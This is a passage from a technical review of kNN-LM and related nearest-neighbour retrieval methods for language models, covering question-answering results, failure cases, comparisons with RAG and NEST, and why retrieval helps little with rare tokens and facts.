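| Natural Questions, with neighbours | 22.53 | 24.00 | 20.58 |
| HotpotQA, model alone | 22.72 | 25.14 | 20.96 |
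| HotpotQA, with neighbours | 22.53 | 24.48 | 20.80 |

Perplexity improved for all three models, but five of the six question-answering scores fell, though the changes were tiny. If the test used all 3,610 Natural Questions items, the largest change on that set (0.65 points) would equal about 23 answers. On their own, the results on these two question sets show that retrieval did not help, but they are weak evidence that it did harm.

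The evidence of harm is stronger on four multiple-choice knowledge tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU). All 12 scores fell, by 0.1 to 3.5 points.

The results may be poor partly because the datastore lacked many of the answers. The answers in both Natural Questions and HotpotQA come from Wikipedia, but only 140 million of the datastore's tokens came from there, while 443 million came from news and the rest from reviews. English Wikipedia has about 5 billion tokens, so the datastore covered roughly 3% of it.

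The datastore of mathematics textbooks serves as a comparison because it should contain almost none of the answers. With it, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B scored 21.14, 23.04 and 20.56 on Natural Questions. With the mixed datastore, they scored higher by 1.4 points, 1.0 points and almost nothing, respectively. Relevant text was therefore less harmful than irrelevant text, but it raised only one model above its score without retrieval.

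### How neighbours replaced correct answers

Geng and colleagues published several cases in which the base model was right and the neighbours changed its answer to a wrong one.

One question was "who is the largest supermarket chain in the uk?", and the base model correctly answered "Tesco". One retrieved context, from a news story about opening hours, ended with "Supermarket giant" and was followed by "Asda". Another, about discount chains taking customers from the "Big Four supermarkets", was followed by "Tesco". The combined prediction was "Asda".

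All of these contexts require the name of a British supermarket, but the search did not distinguish the largest chain from other large ones. Without BERT-kNN's keyword filter, the neighbours may indicate only the category of the answer, which a 7-billion-parameter model can usually infer without retrieval.

Another question was about which type of four-engine heavy bomber, introduced in 1938, is kept in a hangar at an airport in Texas. The base model answered "The B-17 Flying Fortress". With neighbours, the answer became "The B-25 Mitchell", a two-engine aircraft. The published neighbours were all contexts ending in "B-", from stories about old warplanes. One continued with "17" and two with "25".

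A similar error occurred on a question about whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older. The neighbours were contexts that ended in a first name, and the answer changed from "Terry Richardson" to "Terry Gilliam", who was not in the question. Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to names that occur often in the datastore.

In both cases, the answer started correctly, but the retrieved neighbours led to a wrong token later on. Retrieval can cause this error at several points in a long name.

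The neighbours also failed on a question that required two facts. It asked which actor starred in the series *Stargate SG-1* and had a guest role in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The base model correctly answered "Don S. Davis". The two facts are in separate Wikipedia paragraphs, but the search found only passages about *Stargate SG-1*. One passage listed cast members and continued with "Michael", and the final answer was "Michael Shanks", another actor from the series.

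At λ = 0.2, neighbours can overturn a lead of at most 0.25 in the base model's probabilities, and at λ = 0.1 a lead of at most 0.11. The base model therefore probably had low confidence in these answers, even though it ranked them first. Geng and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate failures, so the examples do not show how often each type of failure occurs.

### When the datastore contains the test answers

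To test whether better retrieval would solve the problem, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the question sets, including the test questions and their answers. The scores without retrieval match those of Llama-3-8B in the main experiment.

| | Perplexity, model alone | Perplexity, answers stored | Score, model alone | Score, answers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64 | 46.40 |
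| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14 | 49.85 |
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80 | 95.60 |

The model still scored below 50 on both sets of written answers, even though the datastore contained the answers. Geng and colleagues concluded that kNN-LM often fails to determine the correct answer even with perfect retrieval, and that this limits how well it can reason.

The perplexities suggest a simpler explanation: λ was too low. If λ is 0.1 and the neighbours put all their probability on the right token, the mixture gives that token a probability of at least 0.1, so perplexity cannot exceed 1/0.1 = 10. If the base model gives the token almost no probability, perplexity will be only slightly below 10. All three reported values are between 8.15 and 9.41.

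The neighbours may therefore have identified the right tokens almost every time. But at λ = 0.1, a wrong token still ranks first if its probability in the base model exceeds the right token's by more than 0.11. This would also explain the much higher score on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, where the right answer only has to beat the other listed options, while each token of a written answer has to beat every other token in the vocabulary.

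This explanation is inferred from the published figures, and testing a higher λ could check it. If it is right, 46.40 is a limit for one setting of λ, not for the method.

Geng and colleagues did search for a better λ, but with the ordinary mixed datastore. Using a small set of labelled examples from OpenBookQA and HotpotQA, they started at λ = 0.5 and adjusted it to maximise the probability of the correct answers. They also varied the temperature and tried between 16 and 2,048 neighbours. The best λ was close to 0, so the neighbours were not worth including at any fixed weight.

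Together, the two experiments show how much a fixed λ can limit retrieval. If λ is set low enough to suit mostly unhelpful neighbours, even perfect neighbours cannot correct a confident mistake by the model.

### Comparison with RAG and further training

A common alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a model retrieved passages to read. Another is continued pretraining, which further trains all the model's weights on the text that would otherwise go into the datastore.

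In *MLP Memory*, Wei and colleagues compared these methods using the same 2021 copy of Wikipedia. For kNN-LM, they followed Geng and colleagues in setting λ to 0.1 and the temperature to 10. RAG gave the model the top five documents from a vector search.

They used five question sets. Besides Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, these included WebQuestions, which has questions that the database Freebase can answer, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores are in per cent:

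| | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.18 | 32.09 | 56.91 | 29.16 | 22.72 | 32.81 |
| with kNN-LM | 23.16 | 33.46 | 57.31 | 29.22 | 22.66 | 33.16 |
| with RAG | 14.60 | 36.71 | 62.20 | 31.59 | 19.60 | 32.94 |
| after continued pretraining | 12.90 | 31.55 | 58.81 | 29.56 | 15.49 | 29.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.63 | 29.28 | 57.65 | 32.09 | 20.96 | 32.12 |
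| with kNN-LM | 21.05 | 30.51 | 57.77 | 32.33 | 21.20 | 32.57 |
| with RAG | 22.56 | 24.90 | 54.21 | 35.47 | 29.77 | 33.38 |
| after continued pretraining | 12.16 | 34.06 | 61.21 | 29.18 | 16.04 | 30.53 |

kNN-LM raised the average by 0.35 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.45 for Mistral-7B. It did little harm on any set, and its largest gains (1.2 to 1.4 points) were on WebQuestions. Those questions resemble the database facts in LAMA, where neighbours had helped BERT most.

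Geng and colleagues used the same λ and temperature for Mistral-7B with their mixed datastore and with all of Wikipedia, so its results also show how much a more complete datastore helps. Switching to Wikipedia raised the model's Natural Questions score from 20.58 to 21.05 and its HotpotQA score from 20.80 to 21.20. Missing text therefore seems to account for only a small part of the disappointing results.

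The RAG results are harder to trust. RAG lowered Llama-2-7B's score on Natural Questions by 8.6 points but raised Mistral-7B's by 1.9. On TriviaQA, it raised Llama-2-7B's score by 5.3 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 3.4. Both models used the same retriever and the same text, so poor retrieval cannot explain why the effects were opposite.

Wei and colleagues argue that distracting details in the documents misled the models, and show examples in which RAG failed even though a document contained the answer. Answer format is another possible cause, because they report exact match for these questions and a long input could easily change how a model phrases a correct answer. They did not publish the prompts, so readers cannot check this.

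Continued pretraining produced a similar pattern. It raised Mistral-7B's score on TriviaQA by 3.6 points but lowered its score on Natural Questions by 8.5, although Wikipedia contains the answers to both sets of questions. Wei and colleagues suggest that the further training made the models lose earlier abilities. A change in how the models phrase answers could also explain the lower score.

There is also some doubt about the scoring. The scores for the unaided models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are identical to those from Geng and colleagues, who describe them as token F1. Token F1 and exact match rarely give the same result, so one of the papers has probably mislabelled its scores. If the unaided scores are F1 and the RAG scores are exact match, the comparison understates RAG.

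kNN-LM was also at a disadvantage in one respect. The paper's own method, a trained network that imitates kNN distributions without a search, averaged 36.06 with Mistral-7B. Wei and colleagues tuned its λ separately for each task, but they left λ at 0.1 for kNN-LM.

The results indicate that kNN-LM with λ = 0.1 barely changes accuracy. They do not show that it is roughly as good as well-implemented RAG, even though the averages are close.

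### Finding passages before tokens

NEST, whose rules for setting λ and copying text an earlier section described, comes closer to BERT-kNN because it also narrows the text first. Li and colleagues divided Wikipedia into about 33 million passages of fewer than 200 tokens each. For each question, the program works as follows:

1. It searches the passages with both BM25 and a vector retriever, combines the scores and keeps the top 40.
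2. It runs the base model over those passages and stores a key for every token. This makes a temporary datastore of at most 8,000 entries.
3. For each token of the answer, it finds the 1,024 nearest entries and mixes their values into the base model's prediction.

The passage search also removes tokens whose contexts look similar but are about something else, the type of error that produced "Asda" and "B-25".

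Li and colleagues compared NEST with a simpler version of kNN-LM that uses the same passages but a fixed λ of 0.3 and no copying. They also tested RAG with the top three passages, and RAG combined with NEST. The base models were three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions.

The table shows answer recall, the percentage of outputs that contain a listed answer. The averages cover Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

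| | Natural Questions, 7B | 13B | 70B | Average of four sets, 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38.9 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 35.0 | 37.2 | 44.1 |
| kNN-LM with passage search | 42.4 | 43.5 | 51.2 | 37.2 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| NEST | 43.2 | 44.2 | 51.6 | 37.1 | 38.4 | 45.2 |
| RAG | 48.4 | 51.6 | 55.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| RAG and NEST | 48.8 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 49.8 |

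NEST raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions by 4.3 points, but RAG raised it by 9.5. The difference was larger on HotpotQA, where NEST added 2.9 points and RAG added 13.5. RAG used only three passages, while NEST could take tokens from 40.

Adding NEST to RAG changed the average by less than half a point at every model size. Once the relevant passages are in the model's context, the neighbours seem to add little beyond what the model has already used.

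Answer recall may also overstate NEST's performance, because it does not penalise long outputs and a longer output has more chances to contain a listed answer. On Natural Questions, the smallest model took 93% of its tokens from Wikipedia, in spans that averaged 18 tokens. When asked who sings "Does He Love You" with Reba McEntire, the 70-billion-parameter version named Linda Davis and also gave the song's release date, album and theme.

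In generated biographies, NEST raised the smallest model's factual accuracy score from 27.2 to 38.9, while RAG raised it to 56.5. The largest model scored 34.2 alone, 41.6 with NEST, 52.9 with RAG and 59.2 with both. This was the only clear case in which adding NEST improved on RAG alone. Li and colleagues note that the accuracy score penalises short outputs and that RAG had shortened the largest model's biographies.

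Li and colleagues tested both methods on TruthfulQA by measuring whether each output was more similar to a true answer than to a false one. Nearest-neighbour retrieval mostly improved the results, while RAG made them worse at every model size, perhaps because the retrieved passages described the myths the questions were about. But Wei and colleagues found that RAG helped more than nearest-neighbour retrieval on the same set when they compared the probabilities of true and false answers. The result therefore depends on the measure or the set-up.

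NEST also appeared to match RAG on MMLU with the smallest model. Both scored 40.7, compared with 37.2 for the model alone. With the larger models, NEST scored within 0.3 points of the model alone, and NEST combined with RAG scored within 0.1 points of RAG. The smallest model's results would fit this pattern if the scores for NEST and the combination were switched, so the two may have been swapped by mistake in the published results.

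### Questions that need several statements

In a datastore, each entry contributes one token to the prediction. This is a poor fit for questions whose answers no single sentence states.

BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, tested kNN-LM on science questions that each came with up to 25 statements, of which up to 12 were needed for the answer. One question was what type of body Phobos is, and the relevant statements were "Phobos orbits Mars", "Mars is a kind of planet" and "Moons orbit planets".

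None of the three contains the fact that Phobos is a moon, so a search for text similar to the question cannot find the answer in one place. kNN-LM also has a more basic problem here, because it stores a token only as the continuation of earlier text, and "Moons" is the first word of its statement. The word is therefore part of a key but never a value, so retrieving that statement cannot raise the probability of "moon".

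The other systems in the comparison read whole statements before answering. All the models had between 220 and 270 million parameters, and the table shows token F1 in per cent:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| kNN-LM | 8.1 |
| REALM | 13.1 |
| FiD, with the DPR retriever | 27.3 |
| ATLAS, with the Contriever retriever | 33.1 |
| Flan-T5, with the Contriever retriever | 39.7 |

kNN-LM's score did not improve when BehnamGhader and colleagues gave it more of the necessary statements and no irrelevant ones. The scores for Flan-T5, FiD and ATLAS did improve, but REALM's did not, because it takes its answer from one statement at a time.

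The test was not entirely fair to kNN-LM. Its base model had been trained only to predict Wikipedia text, while the other models' training had included question answering. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions, kNN-LM ranked the right answer higher only 24% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the set-up suited it badly. However, kNN-LM also came last at ranking complete statements, a task much closer to its training than answering questions.

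The same limitation appears in arithmetic with a larger model. In one example from Geng and colleagues, the question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asked for the number of instruments. The base model correctly answered 11. The neighbours were unrelated contexts from mathematics textbooks that continued with numbers such as 10 and 14, and retrieval changed the answer to 10. The neighbours correctly indicated that a number should come next, but the right number depended on a calculation that no stored context contained.

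### Why the gains are smaller than on cloze questions

Nearest-neighbour retrieval raised BERT-base's average score on LAMA by 11.7 points. With Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, retrieval from a whole datastore changed scores on written answers by between −0.7 and +1.4 points. Several differences between the experiments could explain this gap, and researchers have tested only some of them.

The missing filter probably matters most, because BERT-kNN itself scored below BERT when it had no filter. No study has tested a larger model both with and without a filter. Li and colleagues began with the filtered version because computing keys for billions of tokens took too much computation. The closest comparison is between their filtered kNN-LM, which gained 3.5 points on Natural Questions with Llama-2-Chat 7B, and the unfiltered kNN-LM in *MLP Memory*, which gained nothing with Llama-2-7B. Both used a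 2021 copy of Wikipedia, but they also differed in λ, scoring and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions.

The low λ has been only partly tested. Geng and colleagues found that no higher value helped on HotpotQA, but their datastore contained little of Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues used all of Wikipedia but did not vary λ for kNN-LM. A higher λ would probably help only with better retrieval. NEST, for example, benefited from a variable λ while using filtered passages.

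The form of the question also matters. Unlike a cloze question, "Where was Hans Gefors born?" does not look like the beginning of a stored sentence. BehnamGhader and colleagues asked for the same information in both forms and counted how many of the necessary statements the search found. kNN-LM's retrieval accuracy was 16 points lower for questions than for statements. Their model was small and their statements were about science, but the test directly supports this explanation. A program could rewrite each question as an unfinished statement before searching, though none of these studies measured whether that would raise accuracy in a larger model.

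Stronger base models leave fewer errors for retrieval to correct. Among the Llama-2-Chat models, the gain from filtered neighbours on Natural Questions fell from 3.5 points at 7 billion parameters to 1.1 at 70 billion. But a lack of errors to correct cannot be the main reason for the smaller models' results, because they still got most Natural Questions items wrong.

Longer answers may also reduce the gains, because a wrong neighbour can divert an answer at any token. The B-25 example shows that this happens, but no one has measured how often. Differences in scoring add further uncertainty, since LAMA scores a single token while the other tests score a whole piece of text.

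### Current models

The largest model in these experiments is Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Newer models answer many more questions from their weights alone, and developers usually give them further information through web search.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for two leading models from 2025 on a set of Google tests. On closed-book questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and GPT-5 scored 55.8%. On the part that allows web search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and GPT-5 scored about 77%. The two parts test different abilities, so the differences between a model's two scores do not measure how much search improved its answers.

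Closed-book scores also depend on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. *SimpleQA Verified*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how Epoch runs a test of 1,000 short factual questions, which the test's creators chose because they were difficult for earlier models. Given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

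In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Across the models it retested, refusals fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. A low closed-book score from before this change may therefore reflect caution as well as missing knowledge.

Gemini 3 Pro missed almost a quarter of the closed-book questions, so a method that improves recall could still help. Calderon and colleagues also found that the model often failed to recall facts it had stored. But none of the nearest-neighbour experiments used a model this strong, and an outside researcher could not easily run such an experiment without access to the model's hidden vectors. Web search needs only text, so it works with any model that can read the results.

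## Why stored neighbours help, and whether rare facts benefit

A datastore can improve a model's predictions without adding new information. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on the 103 million tokens of WikiText-103 and built the datastore from the same tokens. Retrieval lowered perplexity on unseen articles from 18.65 to 16.12.

If the datastore helps because it keeps details that the model's weights lose, rare facts should benefit most. If it mainly corrects a general weakness in how the model turns vectors into predictions, rare facts might gain little, and a correction that uses fewer resources might work as well.

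### Memorising text in the weights

Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a model could memorise its training text in its weights, but that doing so would make its vectors less useful for new text. A datastore holds the text without changing the vectors.

To test this, they trained a second model without dropout, a technique that discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. This model learned to predict every token of the training text perfectly, but its perplexity on unseen text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the ordinary model. Mixing its predictions into the ordinary model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, while the datastore lowered it by 1.9.

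Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with a copy of their model that they trained further until it overfitted. This copy did not help either, and they listed memorisation among the "probably wrong" explanations for kNN-LM's success. That conclusion seems too broad. Both experiments show that memorising text in the weights does not replace a datastore. But a model can reproduce its training sentences perfectly and still fail to apply them to a new context, so the stored text may still matter.

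The passage ending "as Micaela in Bizet's" shows how stored text can supply a fact. The passage is about a singer named Gauthier. The part of the closest stored context that Khandelwal and colleagues quote is about Mahler and mentions neither Gauthier nor Micaela, but it also names Bizet. With λ at 0.25, the neighbours raised the probability of "Carmen" from 0.167 to 0.28.

Other successes depended on near-copies in the training text. A test passage about Anzac Day described people gathering at memorials "to honour" the dead, and the training text contained almost the same paragraph. The base model gave "honour" a probability of 0.025, while the neighbours gave it 0.995. When Drozdov and colleagues removed overlapping text, they found that such cases account for much of the gain on WikiText-103.

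Matching short phrases exactly helps much less than vector search. Khandelwal and colleagues mixed in an n-gram model, which predicts a word from what followed the preceding few words in the training text, and perplexity improved by only about 0.2. An n-gram model cannot give more weight to an article on the right subject, as vector search can.

### A second output layer

kNN-LM's keys come from just before the last feed-forward network, while the base model's output layer uses the vector that comes out of it. Adding a datastore therefore makes two changes at once, because it brings in stored contexts and also a second prediction from a different vector.

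Xu and colleagues separated these changes. They froze the base model and trained a new output layer, the same size as the original, on one vector or the other. They then mixed the new layer's predictions with the base model's. The base model alone had a perplexity of 21.75. For this comparison, the datastore measured similarity by the inner product of two vectors, as an output layer does.

| | Vector before the last feed-forward network | Vector after it |
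|---|---|---|
| New layer alone | 22.58 | 20.92 |
| New layer mixed with base model | 20.35 | 20.69 |
| Datastore mixed with base model | 19.10 | 21.10 |

The new layer that used the earlier vector was worse than the base model alone, but mixing their predictions lowered perplexity by 1.4 points. The two presumably make different errors, which partly cancel out when averaged. Xu and colleagues calculate that this improvement, which requires no search or stored text, is about 55% of the gain from a datastore.

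The rest of the improvement seems to depend on having many stored contexts. Giving each word up to nine vectors in the new layer didn't help further, while perplexity fell almost steadily as the datastore grew from 5% to 100% of its full size. The distances also matter, since perplexity improved by at most 0.5 when Xu and colleagues kept the retrieved tokens but ignored how close each one was.

They also found, to their surprise, that approximate search gave better results than exact search:

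| Choice of neighbours | Distances | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 19.74 |
| Approximate | Exact | 19.67 |
| Approximate | Approximate | 19.17 |

Approximate search may work as regularisation, keeping the neighbours' predictions from fitting the training text too closely. It helped most with long words and words that appear in many different contexts. Exact search was better for predictable words such as "Francisco", which nearly always follows "San".

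Temperature explains part of this result. The table uses a temperature of 1, at which exact distances give a few neighbours most of the weight. Once Xu and colleagues tuned the temperature, exact distances worked better than approximate ones with the full datastore, although approximate neighbours kept a small advantage over exact ones. Khandelwal and colleagues had found exact distances better even at a temperature of 1, so the effect also depends on the model.

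The datastore helped larger base models less. It lowered perplexity by 3.41 points (19%) for a GPT-2 model with 82 million parameters and by 0.80 points (8%) for one with 774 million.

These figures are averages over all the words in Wikipedia articles, and Xu and colleagues did not test factual questions. An extra output layer has one vector for "Stockholm", however many people were born there, while a datastore has a separate entry for each mention. The layer may therefore recover less of the gain on rare facts than on ordinary words.

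### Facts stated with irrelevant details

Xu and colleagues suspected that the output layer limited the model. It computes the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens from a single vector of about 1,000 numbers, so it cannot produce every possible distribution. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, tested whether the bottleneck explains the gain. For each context, they looked for the vector z that would make the existing output layer reproduce kNN-LM's prediction as closely as possible:

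z* = argmin_z KL[f(z) ‖ p_kNN-LM]

where f is the output layer with its weights fixed, and KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions. If the bottleneck were responsible, even the best vector would leave perplexity close to the base model's 20.13. Instead it fell to 16.76, about the same as kNN-LM's 16.92. The output layer can therefore express the better predictions, but the model does not compute the vectors that would produce them.

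Chiang and colleagues then proposed that models learn facts together with irrelevant details. For example, a model trained on the sentence "I was drunk when I left the party, so it was dangerous to drive" may connect the danger to the party, and fail to apply the fact that driving drunk is dangerous when no party is mentioned.

They tested this with made-up facts about 500 villagers, each with one to five children. The training sentences had the form "[villager], who [description], is the parent of [child]", and the test sentences left out the description. For a villager with four children, a perfect model would give each child a probability of 1/4.

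GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell far short of this after training on the sentences. Neighbours from the training sentences improved its predictions, and results with Mistral-7B were similar. Perplexity on this test fell modestly, from 19.66 to 17.69. A small network trained to predict the stored values from the same keys lowered it to 10.76, so the vectors contained much more information about the right child than the nearest-neighbour search extracted.

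This explanation is the most relevant to factual recall, because a short question usually lacks the details that surrounded the fact in the training text. But the villager sentences all follow one template, while real text often contains several wordings of a fact. Jang and colleagues found that varied training formats made facts much easier to recall, so the problem may be worse for facts stated only once or twice than for well-known ones.

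Chiang and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a conversational version of the test, and it failed too. They concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, but one model trained on a small artificial data set is weak support for such a general claim. They also acknowledge that the reason neighbours help is "not fully clear".

### Most tokens get worse

Retrieval can lower perplexity even while making most predictions worse. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* reports that neighbours lowered the probability of the right token in 58% of cases and raised it in the other 42%. The test used GPT-2 small and a WikiText-103 datastore, with λ at 0.25. Retrieval made predictions worse more often than better for every part of speech, including nouns and names.

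Perplexity still fell from 14.8 to 12.6, an average drop in log loss of 0.16 per token. At this λ, bad neighbours can raise a token's log loss by at most 0.29. For the tokens that improved, log loss must therefore have fallen by between about 0.38 and 0.78 on average, so retrieval multiplied their probability by roughly 1.5 to 2.2.

Retrieval did not improve generated text. The researchers gave the model the first 100 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations, and they preferred the version without retrieval 51% of the time. They often disagreed, so this test could have missed a small difference.

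An automatic measure of factual content showed no improvement either. It compared the names in each continuation with those in the real article, and the score was 0.14 without retrieval and 0.13 with it. The test is crude because a continuation can be accurate and still mention different people and places.

The neighbours also became less useful as the generated text grew longer. Their predictions spread over more tokens, and did so faster than the base model's own predictions. This is probably because the query vectors increasingly came from text the model had written, which differed from the human-written text in the datastore. The problem should affect short factual answers less.

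### Rare tokens

Khandelwal and colleagues believed that neighbours help most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. Their evidence was examples they found by looking for cases where the neighbours did much better than the model.

Nishida and colleagues tested the idea systematically with GPT-2 XL. They re-split WikiText-103 so that the test articles contained many word sequences that occur only once in the collection. Retrieving neighbours lowered perplexity by 25% on the original test articles (from 14.37 to 10.74), but by only 9% on the new ones (from 17.30 to 15.68).

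They then grouped the tokens in the new test articles by how often each occurs in the datastore. For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences, the neighbours gave the right token a lower average probability than the base model did. The difference was largest below 1,000 occurrences. The neighbours were as good as the model or better only for more common tokens. Changing the number of neighbours or the temperature did not remove the pattern.

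The table shows the averages for four tokens, with 1,024 neighbours:

| Right token | Occurrences in datastore | Probability from base model | Probability from neighbours | Cases with the token among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 99% |

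At λ = 0.25, the mixture lowers the average probability of "FreeBSD" from 0.32 to 0.25 and raises that of "song" from 0.42 to 0.45.

Part of the problem is that the search often misses the rarest tokens, even when it retrieves 1,024 neighbours. In 60% of cases it did find at least one of the five entries for "intoxicated", which is impressive in a datastore of 117 million entries, but the other neighbours still received most of the weight.

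Nishida and colleagues identified three properties of rare tokens that make the search harder:

- **Scattered keys.** The distances between a rare token's keys and their average position vary more than those of a common token. Some keys are therefore unusually far from the rest.
- **Mixed neighbourhoods.** For most entries of tokens that occur fewer than 10 times, the nearest other entry has a different token as its value.
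- **Larger compression errors.** Compression distorts the keys of rare tokens most, and it was coarser here than in the original kNN-LM. GPT-2 XL's keys have 1,600 numbers, so a 64-byte code has one byte for every 25 numbers instead of every 16.

The evidence for these causes is uneven. A token that occurs only once must have a different token as its nearest neighbour, so part of the second result is automatic. Compression errors correlated only weakly (−0.20) with retrieval's effect on each token, so better compression alone would probably not solve the problem. Nishida and colleagues suggest giving rare tokens more weight or adjusting the vectors for token frequency, but they did not test either.

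The comparison may also understate how much neighbours would help on factual questions. In the published example for "FreeBSD", the article had already used the name before the model had to predict it after "Although for legal reasons". A language model can often predict a repeated name by copying it from the earlier text. A factual question doesn't contain its own answer, so the base model would not have this advantage.

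### Rare words in the context

A common token can also appear in a context with rare words. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* tests a similar case by giving models pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checking whether the correct sentence receives the higher probability. It groups the pairs by the average frequency of their content words, counting fewer than 1,000 occurrences as low and more than 10,000 as high.

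The table shows the share of pairs that GPT-2 XL got right, with 16 neighbours and λ at 0.25:

| | Frequent words, model alone | With neighbours | Rare words, model alone | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 96% | 95% | 71% | 83% |
| Wh-questions | 93% | 93% | 69% | 74% |
| Relative clauses | 89% | 95% | 41% | 70% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by an average of 15 points for sentences with rare words and 2 points for those with frequent words. A gap remained in all three constructions. A much smaller model, trained on 50 million words of the kind children hear, showed a similar pattern.

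These gains don't necessarily contradict the results from Nishida and colleagues, because the tests measure different things. The two sentences in a pair about agreement may share the same rare words and differ only in a common word such as "is" or "are", so the neighbours can help the model choose between them without predicting any rare word. Frequent words also left less room for improvement, because the model already got them right about nine times in ten.

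The grammar results do not apply directly to facts. Retrieval helped most when the neighbours included sentences with the same grammatical structure. A datastore contains thousands of those, but it may contain only one sentence stating where a minor composer was born. Datastores with keys based on word meanings alone mostly failed to improve accuracy.

### Rare facts with common answers

Rare facts are still difficult for recent models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what share of the known facts about 600 entities several models could produce. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the facts about the least popular entities, 29% for the middle group and 39% for the most popular.

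The results on rare tokens do not settle whether neighbours can help here, because a rare fact can have a common answer. The frequency of a fact is how often the text states it, while the frequency of a token is how often that word appears for any reason:

| | Fairly common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact stated often | Paris is the capital of France | Einstein was born in Ulm |
| Fact stated rarely | Hans Gefors was born in Stockholm | A little-known painter was born in a small village |

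A common answer is easier to find in the datastore, but neighbours still did worse than the model on average for words that occur fewer than 100,000 times. "Stockholm" almost certainly falls in that range, since even "song" occurs only 67,141 times in the datastore that Nishida and colleagues used.

A search can also return the right answer token without finding the fact. A search for Gefors's birthplace might return "Stockholm" from sentences about other Swedes. This would count as a success in the experiment by Nishida and colleagues, but these neighbours mainly show which birthplaces are common. The bias towards frequent names that Geng and colleagues observed would also favour "Stockholm" over a small village even when the village is correct.

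A fact stated only once has a single entry that directly supports the answer, and that entry has to compete with all the other neighbours. Suppose it is closer to the query than the other k − 1 neighbours by a margin m, and the others are all equally far away. Its share of the weight is:

1 / (1 + (k − 1)·exp(−m/T))

To get at least half of the weight, the entry needs a margin of T × ln(k − 1):

| | 16 neighbours | 1,024 neighbours |
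|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| T = 10 | 27 | 69 |

The entry needs less than half if the other neighbours disagree with one another, but the calculation still suggests that many neighbours and a high temperature are a poor choice for facts stated once. Nishida and colleagues used 1,024 neighbours and a temperature of 10 because these settings gave the lowest perplexity. In the grammar study, 16 neighbours worked better than 1,024 for sentences with rare words.

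A keyword filter like the one in BERT-kNN makes a token's frequency across the whole datastore much less important, because it keeps entries from other people's biographies out of the nearest-neighbour search.

Kassner and Schütze state that BERT-kNN "excels for rare facts", but they base this on its larger gain on LAMA-UHN, which contains hard-to-guess facts. Such facts aren't necessarily rare. Einstein's birthplace, for example, is hard to guess but widely reported. BERT-kNN's large gain on GoogleRE's questions about births and deaths suggests that neighbours can help with obscure people, but Kassner and Schütze did not sort these questions by how often Wikipedia states the answer.

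Training the vectors for retrieval may also help. Min and colleagues report that NPM, which they trained to find matching phrases, is particularly good with rare facts and nearly unseen words. kNN-LM and BERT-kNN use vectors from models trained only to predict words, so their trouble with rare tokens may come partly from the vectors rather than from retrieval.

None of these studies varied the frequency of the fact and the frequency of the answer separately. Researchers could test this directly by counting how many documents state each fact, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and how often each answer token occurs in the datastore. Comparing the base model with and without neighbours in each of the four groups above would show which kind of rarity causes the problem. Repeating the comparison with a keyword filter would show how much of the problem the filter removes.

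## Adding, removing and tracing stored facts

A datastore is a table, so a developer can change its contents by editing rows. Changing a fact in a model's weights requires further training, which can also change other answers. A network trained to imitate the datastore search has the same problem, because it also stores its knowledge in weights.

To add text to the datastore, a program runs the base model over it and appends a row with a key and a value for each token. To remove text, the program deletes the rows that came from it, so each row needs an ID that points to its place in the source text. The same IDs can be used to trace an answer by looking up the original passages for the neighbours with the most weight.

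Correcting a single word takes more work than changing one stored value, because the model computed the keys for later words from text that included the old word. kNN-LM processes 3,072 tokens of WikiText-103 at a time, so one correction can affect up to about 3,000 later keys.

### Swapping datastores

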